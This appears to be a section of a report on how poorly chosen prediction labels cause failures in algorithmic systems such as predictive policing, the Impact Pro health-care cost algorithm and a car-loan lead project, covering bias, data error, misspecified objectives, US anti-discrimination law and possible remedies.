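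Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They imagined an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With n_A balls for A and n_B for B, out of n in total, the expected number of new balls per day is

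A: λ_A · n_A / n

B: λ_B · n_B / n,

where λ is the chance of discovering a crime on a visit. Crime counts twice here, once through λ and once through the number of balls that earlier crimes added. If λ_A is even slightly larger than λ_B, A's share of the patrols tends towards 100% in the long run. If the two rates are equal, nothing pulls the shares towards equality, so a neighbourhood that starts with two-thirds of the balls will keep two-thirds of the patrols on average.

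Reaching that long-run result can take many patrols, though. Suppose each neighbourhood starts with ten balls, and the police discover a crime on 60% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. A then has about 55% of the crime. Ignoring random variation, its share of patrols would be 56% after 100 visits, 65% after 1,000, 73% after 10,000 and 80% after 100,000. A city that logged a hundred patrols a day would reach 80% in under three years, but a small town might never notice the problem.

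Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that counts fewer of the crimes discovered in places the police visit often. If the police add a ball for A only with probability n_B / n, and a ball for B only with probability n_A / n, the expected additions are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, and A's share settles at the correct 55%. Including crimes that residents report slows the runaway effect but doesn't remove it.

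The urn model therefore fits the data error reading fairly well. The police record every discovered crime correctly, but their earlier decisions determine which crimes they discover, as with other selective labels. A statistical correction can fix this without a new objective, but the areas with the most crime may still not be those where a patrol would prevent the most. The model assumes that patrols never deter anyone. If they did, recorded crime in heavily patrolled areas might fall, and the feedback loop could weaken or reverse.

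### Trials with real patrols

The field trials mostly measured whether predictive policing reduces crime. In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) randomly chose each day whether officers received an algorithm's map or a crime analyst's map. They reported that patrols based on the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated a different programme in Shreveport, Louisiana, for RAND and found no statistically significant reduction in property crime.

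Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) used the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias in arrests. The racial and ethnic makeup of those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, but the random assignment makes the comparison fairly credible.

The Los Angeles comparison of an algorithm's maps with an analyst's doesn't settle whether patrols and police records form a feedback loop. An analyst who works from the same records may share the algorithm's bias, and the two maps would then lead to similar arrests. The forecasts were also for burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so patrols should distort those records much less than they distort records of drug crime.

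A direct test would follow a system through several rounds of retraining and compare its forecasts with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a victim survey. Police could also send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen areas, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. None of these trials did either, so the evidence for a runaway loop in policing still comes mainly from models.

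## Records of how targets were chosen and whose goals they served

A label that works badly for patients or borrowers may suit the organisation that paid for the system. Audits and experiments cannot easily detect this, because they start with a label already chosen. Fieldwork, industry reports and official letters give some evidence of how people chose the label and what they wanted from it.

### How a car-loan project arrived at its label

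*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a data science project developed its label. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor or short credit histories who wanted a car loan and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve lead quality so that dealers would keep buying.

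Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team eventually decided that a good lead was someone the dealer could arrange finance for. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. A model for this needed records of dealers' past decisions, but dealers had little reason to share them, and few did.

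The team then turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. But its suppliers used different ranges; one might report 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research and industry lore suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team reduced the problem to predicting whether a score was above 500.

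The predictions were at best slightly better than a coin toss. Many people scored between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the threshold. Data from the credit bureau Experian might have helped, but the team would have had to buy the data to test them, and decided not to. The company halted the project two months later.

Each step was sensible given the one before, but by the end a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for a person's ability to get finance, which stood in for the quality of a lead. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one bad credit record from another and no longer mentioned how hard it is to define a good lead.

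The two main versions of the project would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, but nearly everyone would have had some chance of an offer. The 500 threshold would have excluded everyone below it, although it might have introduced dealers to people they would previously have overlooked. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is fairer, and the staff did not explicitly debate the question.

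CarCorp's customers were the dealers, and neither version was designed to serve the borrower's interests. Even a perfect prediction of who would get a loan would not show whether that person could afford it.

This project never launched and comes from a single company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects there. Their account makes it plausible that a poor label can result from missing data, privacy law and a tight budget, without anyone deciding it is the right thing to predict.

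### What cost scores were for

Nobody seems to have published comparable field notes on Impact Pro, the health-care spending algorithm, but industry documents show why cost was a natural label for it. Insurers predict what people will cost for several purposes, and for some of them cost is the right quantity to predict. Underwriters need these predictions to set premiums. Since the Affordable Care Act, US insurers that attract healthier customers have also had to compensate those that attract sicker ones, and the size of the payments depends on expected costs.

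The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, has periodically compared the commercial tools. In its 2016 comparison, *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, Hileman and Steele tested more than 40 models, including versions of Impact Pro, on a million people with commercial insurance. They judged each model by how well it predicted each person's total medical costs. They also checked for systematic errors by illness, age, sex, region and generosity of insurance, but not by race. A check by race would probably have found little, because the hospital audit later showed that the scores were close to calibrated for cost across groups.

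Hileman and Steele described Impact Pro as a product for both care management and underwriting, which suggests that cost may have been the right label for only one of these groups of customers. They also warned users to choose a model by measures that fit their own business problem. The federal government had deliberately accepted less predictive power in its own model, which was also in the comparison, to make the scores less sensitive to how doctors chose to record diagnoses.

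Ingenix, which then sold Impact Pro, knew that the actuaries' tests did not cover every use of the models. In a letter replying to the Society's 2007 comparison, Winkelman and Mehmud's *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment*, it pointed out that the study concerned underwriting and payment, and called the use of these models in care management "an equally important area for investigation". Ingenix was asking for research; it did not admit a fault or mention race. In its next comparison, nine years later, the Society still judged the models by cost.

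The industry's vocabulary may have made the difference between cost and health harder to see. *Actuarial Applications* (Kane, 2008), a set of slides by an actuary at a rival firm, distinguished predictive modelling, which forecasts insurance claims "by any means necessary", from risk adjustment, which measures differences in health alone. But it then expressed those differences as relative costs. Convenience also influenced the choice of cost as a target. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost was an efficient summary of a patient's needs, available in many datasets and requiring no cleaning.

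The patients' insurance contracts gave the hospital a financial stake in the cost of their care. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that people widely believed that care management programmes improved patients' health and satisfaction while reducing costs. Saving money was therefore part of the programmes' purpose, and a hospital with this aim would want to know which patients were going to be expensive.

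### How the company and the regulators responded

In its public reply to the audit, the company defended the accuracy of its cost predictions but did not argue that cost was the right thing to predict. Fierce Healthcare, in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, quoted an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault was in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She said good practice was to choose patients using several kinds of information, not just cost.

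New York's regulators put the responsibility on the company. On October 25, 2019, the day after the study came out, the heads of the state's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the regulators cited a state ban on insurers relying on or promoting a discriminatory algorithm. The letter opened an investigation and relied on the published study, so it is not independent evidence that the algorithm was biased.

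Federal politicians mostly asked questions. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. At a Senate hearing four years later, Wyden (2024) said such a flawed system had come into general use because "there was nobody watching".

It is unclear whether customers ever received the label combining health and cost that the company had tested with the auditors. An undated page from Optum describes the software behind Impact Pro as predicting hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits as well as cost. These additional predictions were not necessarily a response to the audit, because Hileman and Steele reported in 2016, before the controversy, that Impact Pro already calculated the chance of a hospital stay.

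In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony for the same Senate hearing, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, though he did not name them. He also said that many developers were selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

### Was the objective wrong, and for whom?

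The misspecification reading holds that the developers gave the system an objective nobody really wanted, and the main objection is that somebody may have wanted it. For example, Passi and Barocas mention that some universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university could offer one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000 a year. If it instead splits the money among four richer students, who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, it collects an extra $240,000 over four years. The poor student then loses the scholarship, even though the predictions may be accurate and the objective may be exactly what the university intended.

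If the hospital mainly wanted to control its spending, the health-care algorithm's objective could be described as correct for the hospital but wrong for its patients. Pointing out the mistake would then not get the label fixed, and someone would have to change the hospital's incentives or overrule it.

LaCroix distinguishes three sources of failure. The first is *objectives*, where a system's formal objective misses what its users want. The second is conflict between *principals*, the people whose interests the system might serve. Some principals build, use or profit from a system, while others are merely affected by it. A system can suit the first group perfectly and still fail the second, so it makes little sense to call it well aligned without saying for whom. The third is *information*, where people cannot see or check what the system does.

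The hospital case may involve all three causes in LaCroix's scheme. Cost was a poor measure of need, hospitals and patients had partly different interests, and only researchers with unusual access could show how the scores worked in practice. LaCroix's own example is predictive policing, and his scheme does not show how much each cause contributed. It is useful here mostly as a warning that improving the label may not resolve a conflict of interest.

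Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, express such a conflict mathematically. Suppose a programme has a limited number of places. For people in group g with recorded characteristics w, let θ(g, w) be their average outcome, t(g, w) their chance of selection and P(g, w) their share of the population. Society wants to maximise

Σ ψ(g) · θ(g, w) · t(g, w) · P(g, w),

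where the sum covers every combination of g and w, and ψ(g) is the weight that society gives to outcomes in group g. A private firm maximises the same expression with its own weights, λ(g), in place of ψ(g). Rambachan and colleagues call the firm discriminatory if it gives less weight to the disadvantaged group.

In this model, a biased label gives a public-spirited planner no reason to change how the algorithm is trained. The planner trains the most accurate predictor of the label, adjusts the predictions using whatever is known about how the label relates to the real outcome, and then sets a different threshold for each group. Problems arise when a firm with different weights makes these choices. If the firm must disclose its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can require it to use the rule an unbiased firm would use, and discrimination falls to zero.

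That result does not fully apply to the hospital. Rambachan and colleagues assume that society and the firm value the same outcome and disagree only about how much each group counts, but a hospital that wants savings values a different outcome. Suppose the programme has one place left. Enrolling one patient would prevent three medical crises and save $1,000, while enrolling another would prevent two and save $4,000. The hospital may choose the second patient and society the first, even if both patients belong to the same group and all the predictions are perfect. Disclosure would reveal that the hospital was maximising savings, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow it.

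The first of two good replies to the claim that the hospital's objective was correct for the hospital is that the tool's stated purpose was health. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting "complex health needs" so that patients could get help with them. Optum promises, on an undated marketing page titled *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, to find the people who "will benefit most" from health programmes. Cost was the wrong label for either purpose. A stated purpose is not always the real one, and marketing is weak evidence of what developers intended. But a hospital that bought the tool on this description could reasonably say that it had not got what it paid for.

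The second reply is that total cost is a poor label even for a hospital that only wants to save money. Such a hospital should look for patients whose costs the programme could prevent, not for everyone with high costs. Someone who needs an expensive drug for life may cost a great deal, but a phone call from a nurse won't reduce that cost.

| Aim | Quantity to predict | Is total cost a good label? |
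|---|---|---|
| Set premiums, or payments between insurers | Total cost | Yes |
| Save money through the care programme | Costs the programme would prevent | Only roughly |
| Help the patients with the greatest needs | Health need | No, and it understates the needs of Black patients |

The auditors' retraining experiment supports this reply, because the avoidable-cost model found more avoidable spending than the total-cost model and selected more Black patients. A financial motive alone would therefore explain why a hospital wanted a cost label, but not why it used total cost. The most likely explanation is that total cost was the industry's standard measure and people carried it over from pricing insurance to choosing patients without checking whether it still suited the purpose.

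This makes misspecification a more plausible explanation, but the conflict of interest remains. A hospital that had already dropped total cost as its label would still have to choose between avoidable cost and a label such as chronic conditions, which picked out sicker patients. In that choice, saving money could conflict with helping the sickest.

### What US law asks about a label

American anti-discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from *disparate impact*, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without enough justification. Passi and Barocas point out that an employer could commit disparate treatment by deliberately choosing a label that stands in for race, though this would be hard to prove. Most proxy labels instead raise the question of disparate impact, which doesn't require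 anyone to have intended the harm.

The best-developed rules concern employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A worker must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another practice that would serve its purpose with less disparity. Retraining a model on a different label is a natural way to look for such an alternative. For example, an employer that ranks applicants by predicted sales might find another measure of performance that serves the business equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

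The business-necessity defence means that the operator's goals matter in law too. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, criticises most academic definitions of fairness for a similar reliance on those goals. They count a decision as biased only if it departs from the decision-maker's objective, usually profit. Kasy imagines a company that promotes people by predicted contribution to profits. It passes over two Black employees because the model predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist called as a witness finds no discrimination, since the algorithm is maximising profits as intended. Kasy would rather ask how the decisions affect the welfare of the people concerned.

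A court's view of the spending algorithm can depend heavily on which objective it accepts as legitimate. The scores were close to fair, by the auditors' test, if the aim was to predict cost, but badly biased if it was to find patients in need. The avoidable-cost label would help a plaintiff because it is a less unequal way to pursue even the financial aim.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care on several grounds, including race. These laws, rather than employment law, apply to how hospitals choose patients. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations, so patients largely depend on the government to bring such cases.

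In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 that bans hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or not. Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

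The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, so it is poorly suited to finding problems with the label. A hospital that searched only for tools using race would have missed the spending algorithm, because its developers had left race out. The algorithm did use age and sex, so the full duty would probably have covered it, but the rule doesn't specifically require hospitals to check what a tool predicts. A cost model with none of the listed inputs would fall outside the duty, although the general ban would still apply.

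Enforcement has also become less likely. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. A federal court struck down the 2024 health rule's protections for gender identity in October 2025. The rule's provisions on race and decision tools were still in force at the end of 2025 but may have changed since.

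New York has gone further in insurance. In July 2024 guidance, described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the state told insurers to test their systems for disproportionate effects on demographic groups and, if they find any, to look for a less biased alternative. This comes close to requiring insurers to try other labels. But the guidance covers underwriting and pricing, where cost is often the right thing to predict, not the choice of patients for extra care.

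## What the three readings recommend fixing

Obermeyer and colleagues explained that the spending algorithm's racial gap had two causes: a label that measured costs instead of illness, and unequal access to care. A developer can choose a different label but can't fix unequal access to care. Someone who sees the failure mainly as unfair treatment may think the unequal access matters more.

### Remedies for bias

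The usual technical response to bias is to compare a system's results by group and constrain the model until they match. How well this works depends on the outcome the auditors use. The invented hospital from earlier spends $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,600 in group B, and it predicts cost perfectly. Suppose each group has 400 patients, 100 each with three, four, five and six conditions, and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more.

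| Check | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients costing $8,000 or more whom the model misses | 0% | 0% |
| Patients costing less than $8,000 whom the model selects | 0% | 0% |
| Patients with four or more conditions whom the model misses | 0% | 33% |

The first two checks use the label, and no model could do better on them. Only the last check, which uses illness, reveals the problem.

An auditor without health data could notice that the programme takes 75% of group A and 50% of group B. At the real hospital, comparing selection rates would have been misleading, because Black patients were sicker overall and the scores already selected them at a slightly higher rate than White patients. Equalising the rates would have cut the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to about 12%.

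Requiring equal selection rates can harm patients even when the label is good. In the diabetes example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, testing everyone with a risk above 1.5% means testing about 85% of people. Testing the riskiest 85% of each group instead would include White patients with a risk of 1% and exclude Asian patients with a risk of just under 2.5%. Leaving race out of the model, another popular constraint, would deny a test to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit.

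A different remedy is to change the institutions that produced the data. Ruha Benjamin (2019) argues for this in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, published in the same issue of *Science* as the audit. She praised the study but objected to some of its language. Rather than say that Black patients "cost less" or lack trust, she would say that institutions value them less and that the medical industry has not earned their trust.

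Benjamin imagines a cost-based tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with pain and bleeding. In this scenario, the tool underestimates the care she needs, the staff send her home, and she dies of cancer. In reality, the hospital admitted Lacks to a segregated ward, and she later died. Benjamin argues that data shaped by past discrimination can harm patients even when nobody using the tool intends it.

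She therefore wants tools that assess how institutions produce risk rather than how risky individuals are. The auditors came close to this when they compared spending on Black and White patients with the same number of conditions, because the difference in spending reflects what the health system did.

Benjamin argues that if institutions valued Black people more, the tool "might work similarly for all". She is right about the gap between groups, which would disappear if spending per condition were equal. But the tool could still be poor at finding sick people of any race. In the retraining experiment, the model trained on cost identified less illness than the model trained on conditions, and unequal spending by race probably explains only part of that difference. Her remedy also doesn't help a hospital choose patients while the institutions are changing.

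### Remedies for data error

If the records are wrong, the obvious remedy is to collect better ones, for example through blood tests for a representative sample of patients or audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Where these are too expensive, a statistical correction may help if someone knows how the errors differ between groups. Developers can also document the quality of their labels so that later users know which ones to distrust.

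*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a *Data Bias Profile*, a short numerical summary that would accompany a dataset and help developers meet the bias-detection requirements of the EU's AI Act. It measures how unequally the dataset represents two groups, how well the other features reveal a person's group, and how much label bias there may be. The last of these is the separation difference,

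SD = ½ [AUC(A⁺, B⁻) − AUC(B⁺, A⁻) + AUC(A) − AUC(B)],

where A is the advantaged group. AUC(A⁺, B⁻) is the chance that a model ranks a random person from A with a positive label above a random person from B with a negative one. AUC(A) and AUC(B) are the same kind of chance within one group. If many of group B's positive labels are wrongly negative, the model should find that group harder to sort, and SD should rise.

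In tests on existing datasets, SD rose as the researchers added label errors, though it barely rose on the COMPAS data. SD is especially useful because it needs no unbiased test data, which developers rarely have.

But SD would miss the fault in the invented hospital. The model there ranks every high-cost patient above every low-cost one, within and between groups, so all four terms equal 1 and SD is 0. SD can detect labels that are erratic for one group, as when doctors miss diagnoses haphazardly, but it is much less suited to a label that is predictable but wrong. The paper also acknowledges that it offers no threshold for how much bias is too much, and that the profile may not distinguish corrupted data from real differences between groups.

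The same experiments suggest that collecting more records with the same bad label will do little good. In US census records, mislabelling a fifth of high-earning women as low earners widened the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that a model recognised, from 8 to 21 percentage points. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, leaving that group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it did in six of eight comparisons. Most of these differences were within the noise, so they don't justify excluding anyone. The paper recommends saving scarce, carefully labelled records for testing and trying several target labels, and someone who suspected a misspecified objective would do the same.

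### Remedies for a misspecified objective

If the developers chose the wrong objective, it is easiest to correct before they train the model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that ethics committees, journals and the bodies that control access to data review targets and labels at that stage. It offers ten prompts for reviewers, including whether the proxy tracks the intended quantity in every population to which the model will apply, and whether a negative label could mean that nobody tested the patient.

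Only studies that make claims about matters such as subgroups, equity or clinical use would face all ten prompts. Reviewers could respond to a poor label by narrowing the study's claims, asking for more documentation or, in the worst cases, refusing approval. Researchers could presumably still publish a cost model as a prediction of cost, but not as a measure of need.

Adebamowo and colleagues say that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check. That is true if reviewers asked only whether cost measures the use of health care. If they had asked whether it measures need, they would have wanted the comparison with illness that the auditors made, and the label would have failed. The proposal's main contribution is therefore to make someone responsible for asking that question early. It is unknown whether committees would have spotted the problem in advance, because the framework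 is based on argument and on cases that were already famous. Hospitals may also buy a finished product without sending it to a research committee.

They also argue that adjusting a model for fairness afterwards cannot repair a badly chosen target. This is slightly too strong, because a hospital that knew how much less it spent on equally sick Black patients could lower the threshold for them and remove much of the gap between groups. But it would still miss patients of either race whose costs don't reflect how sick they are.

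Early review will not catch everything, so operators also need to revise objectives after deployment, using evidence other than the label. The IRS has random audits for this, and a hospital could regularly review the health of a sample of patients whom the score did not flag.

### Uncertain objectives and risk scores

Russell goes further and wants machines to treat their objectives as uncertain from the start. The formal version is an *assistance game*, in which a person knows what they want and a machine has to help them get it without being given the objective. The machine starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does and says. Under certain assumptions, such a machine does not leave the person worse off on average, and it has no incentive to prevent them from switching it off.

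Russell does not apply this to risk scores, although he mentions medical treatment as a case where nobody knows at the start exactly what patients, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want. One modest application would be to train models on several defensible labels and send a case to a person when their predictions differ.

Suppose a hospital has one place left and cannot decide whether chronic conditions or avoidable emergencies are the better guide to need. It gives each label a 50% chance of being right. Enrolling Ana is worth 6 points if conditions are the better guide and nothing otherwise, while enrolling Ben is worth 4 points either way. On average Ana is worth 3 and Ben 4, so a single score based on the average picks Ben. But if a nurse could find out which label was right, the hospital would enrol Ana half the time and Ben the other half, for an average of 5. The value of asking is

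E[max(v_Ana, v_Ben)] − max(E[v_Ana], E[v_Ben]) = 5 − 4 = 1,

where v is the value of enrolling each patient. The nurse's enquiries are worthwhile if they cost less than one point. A fixed score throws this opportunity away.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues did the first half of this by comparing the patients selected under different mixtures of labels. The mixtures agreed on more than half of the top 10% of patients, so a hospital with 10,000 similar patients and 1,000 places could fill more than 500 places automatically and ask staff to fill the rest from the disputed cases. The hospital would have to check mixtures as well as single labels, because a patient who falls just short of the top 10% on every label can still have one of the highest averages. No doctor reviewed the disputed cases in the study.

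Doctors at the audited hospital could consider enrolling some patients below the automatic cutoff, but they barely corrected for the algorithm's bias. This result is discouraging for human review, but it is not a direct test, because the doctors saw only one score and were not warned that another label would have ranked the patient differently. Reviewers would probably need to know why a case had reached them and have time to investigate it.

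Learning the objective from people's behaviour is riskier. Inferring a hospital's aims from its spending might produce a system that treats spending less on Black patients as one of those aims. Russell recognises that people's actions do not always reflect what they want, and that combining the interests of many people is an unsolved problem.

Asking people directly does not give a planner a single objective either, but it does show what people disagree about. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* reports a survey in which 144 Americans divided a budget for free rides to court in an imaginary city where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. Only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail, which was 730. The most popular choice gave half the rides to Black residents and kept 710 people out of jail, and many people wanted to give Black residents more than half.

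### More diverse teams

People who agree on what went wrong can still recommend different fixes. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, describe the spending algorithm's fault as a "mis-specified objective function", but recommend changing who builds such systems. They think a more diverse team might have noticed the problem during design. They cite a 2018 survey in which Black students made up 2.0% of those enrolled in computing PhD programmes in the US and Canada. They propose partnerships with colleges that serve minority students, joint research with affected communities, and more mentoring.

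This is plausible, since the actuaries who compared commercial cost models did not check for errors by race, and a different group of people might have thought to do so. But Kuhlman and colleagues do not test the claim, and noticing a problem may not be enough. The staff at CarCorp argued at length about what made a good sales lead and still ended up predicting credit scores, because those were the data they could get.

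### The case against predicting at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, question whether organisations should make such decisions by prediction at all. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on the predictions. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS, the Allegheny County tool and Impact Pro.

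"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the label may not match the target. The training data may not resemble the people the system will assess, and social outcomes are hard to predict. Changes to an algorithm cannot remove the causes of group disparities, people have little chance to contest their scores, and some will learn to game the system. Only one objection concerns the label, so relabelling would leave most of them unaddressed.

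Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, so critics should not have to prove harm each time. However, the evidence was partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of objection and case, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy. They also chose only cases with enough documentation to support a critique. Their findings are a reasonable argument for moving the burden of proof to developers in high-stakes decisions, but they do not show that the alternatives are better.

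Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predicted risk of death to decide which older Americans should get a new hip or knee. Giving the riskiest 10% of recipients' operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that about four people lose an operation for every futile one avoided. That ratio is correct, but it doesn't count the patients who would get those operations instead.

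One of their alternatives is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery open to every patient would be a poor way to fill the hospital's programme, because a random 3% of patients would have about 3% of all active conditions, compared with 10.5% for the top 3% under the cost label. A lottery among patients with, say, at least four recorded conditions should do much better. Because chance would decide which eligible patients got a place, the hospital could also compare them with those who did not and learn whom the programme helps, an advantage that no risk score has.

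Wang and colleagues also suggest setting priorities by broad categories, such as the age groups and occupations that determined who got the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. People could understand and argue about those rules. For courts, they point to evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances. Courts can send reminders without predicting who will miss a date.

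### Three questions for a failing system

Three questions can help to decide which remedy suits a case. They are this report's own and have no formal backing.

1. Would flawless recording of the label remove the failure? If so, treat it as a data error.
2. Would the failure remain if all groups were alike? If so, removing bias between groups will not be enough.
3. Would the operator, shown the gap between label and goal, want to close it? If not, better design advice is unlikely to help, and someone has to change the operator's incentives or overrule it.

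| Case | Would flawless records remove the failure? | Would it remain if groups were alike? | Would the operator want the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care spending | No | Yes | Partly |
| Re-arrest | Only if they covered every offence | Mostly not | Probably, but courts cannot measure it |
| Tax audits | No, if the goal is to find unpaid tax | Yes, for the same goal | Partly |
| Social media engagement | No | Yes | Doubtful |

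The spending algorithm fits both the bias and the misspecification readings. No one has shown errors in its cost records, and cost would probably be a mediocre guide to illness even if spending did not differ by race. The manufacturer helped test a better label, so it had some interest in closing the gap, but a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might resist a label based on illness.

Tax is the only case where researchers have come close to testing the first question. Elzayn and colleagues ranked returns by the exact amount of over-claimed credits. The racial gap among claimants narrowed but did not close, and the selected returns contained less than half as much under-reported tax as returns selected by the exact total of under-reported tax. Better records would therefore help, but a different label would help more. The IRS has cut the number of these audits, which suggests it wants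 the racial gap to shrink, but by May 2025 it had set no measurable goals for reducing the gap. If its goal is to prevent improper credit payments, the label is roughly right and the second and third questions have different answers.

Re-arrest is harder to classify because "flawless recording" could mean a perfect list of arrests or a perfect list of offences, and only the second would solve the problem. If offenders in every group had the same chance of arrest, arrests would understate each group's offending by the same proportion, and comparisons between groups would be fair. The case is therefore a mixture of data error and bias. Nobody can collect a perfect list of offences, so the argument for measures that need no prediction, such as court reminders, is stronger here than in the hospital case.

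Engagement is the clearest case of a misspecified objective, because platforms already record what users do almost perfectly. But the failure is smaller than critics often suggest, since Twitter users disliked only the political tweets the algorithm selected. A platform that earns money from attention may not want to fix even that. Fixing it need not hurt revenue, though, because the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested increased active use on X.

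### Combining the remedies

The best first step on any of the three readings is to measure the outcome without relying on the label. For example, reviewing the health of a few hundred patients could help an auditor look for unfairness, a statistician estimate a correction and a developer choose a better target. It could also keep them from wasting money on the wrong remedy.

The remedies can conflict. Mhasawade and colleagues found that adding race to a cost model makes it look fairer to an auditor who checks spending but widens the gap in illness. A statistical correction for unequal spending requires race or a close substitute, which conflicts with the idea that a fair model should ignore race. Cleaner cost records would improve a cost model's accuracy and might make people more willing to trust it as a measure of need.

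Relabelling may also take attention away from the institutions. Benjamin worries that talk of biased algorithms will overshadow the discrimination behind the data, and a hospital with a fairer score could think it had dealt with the problem. But waiting for the institutions to change would leave sick patients without help. A hospital could change the label now and publish each year how much it spends on Black and White patients with the same illnesses.
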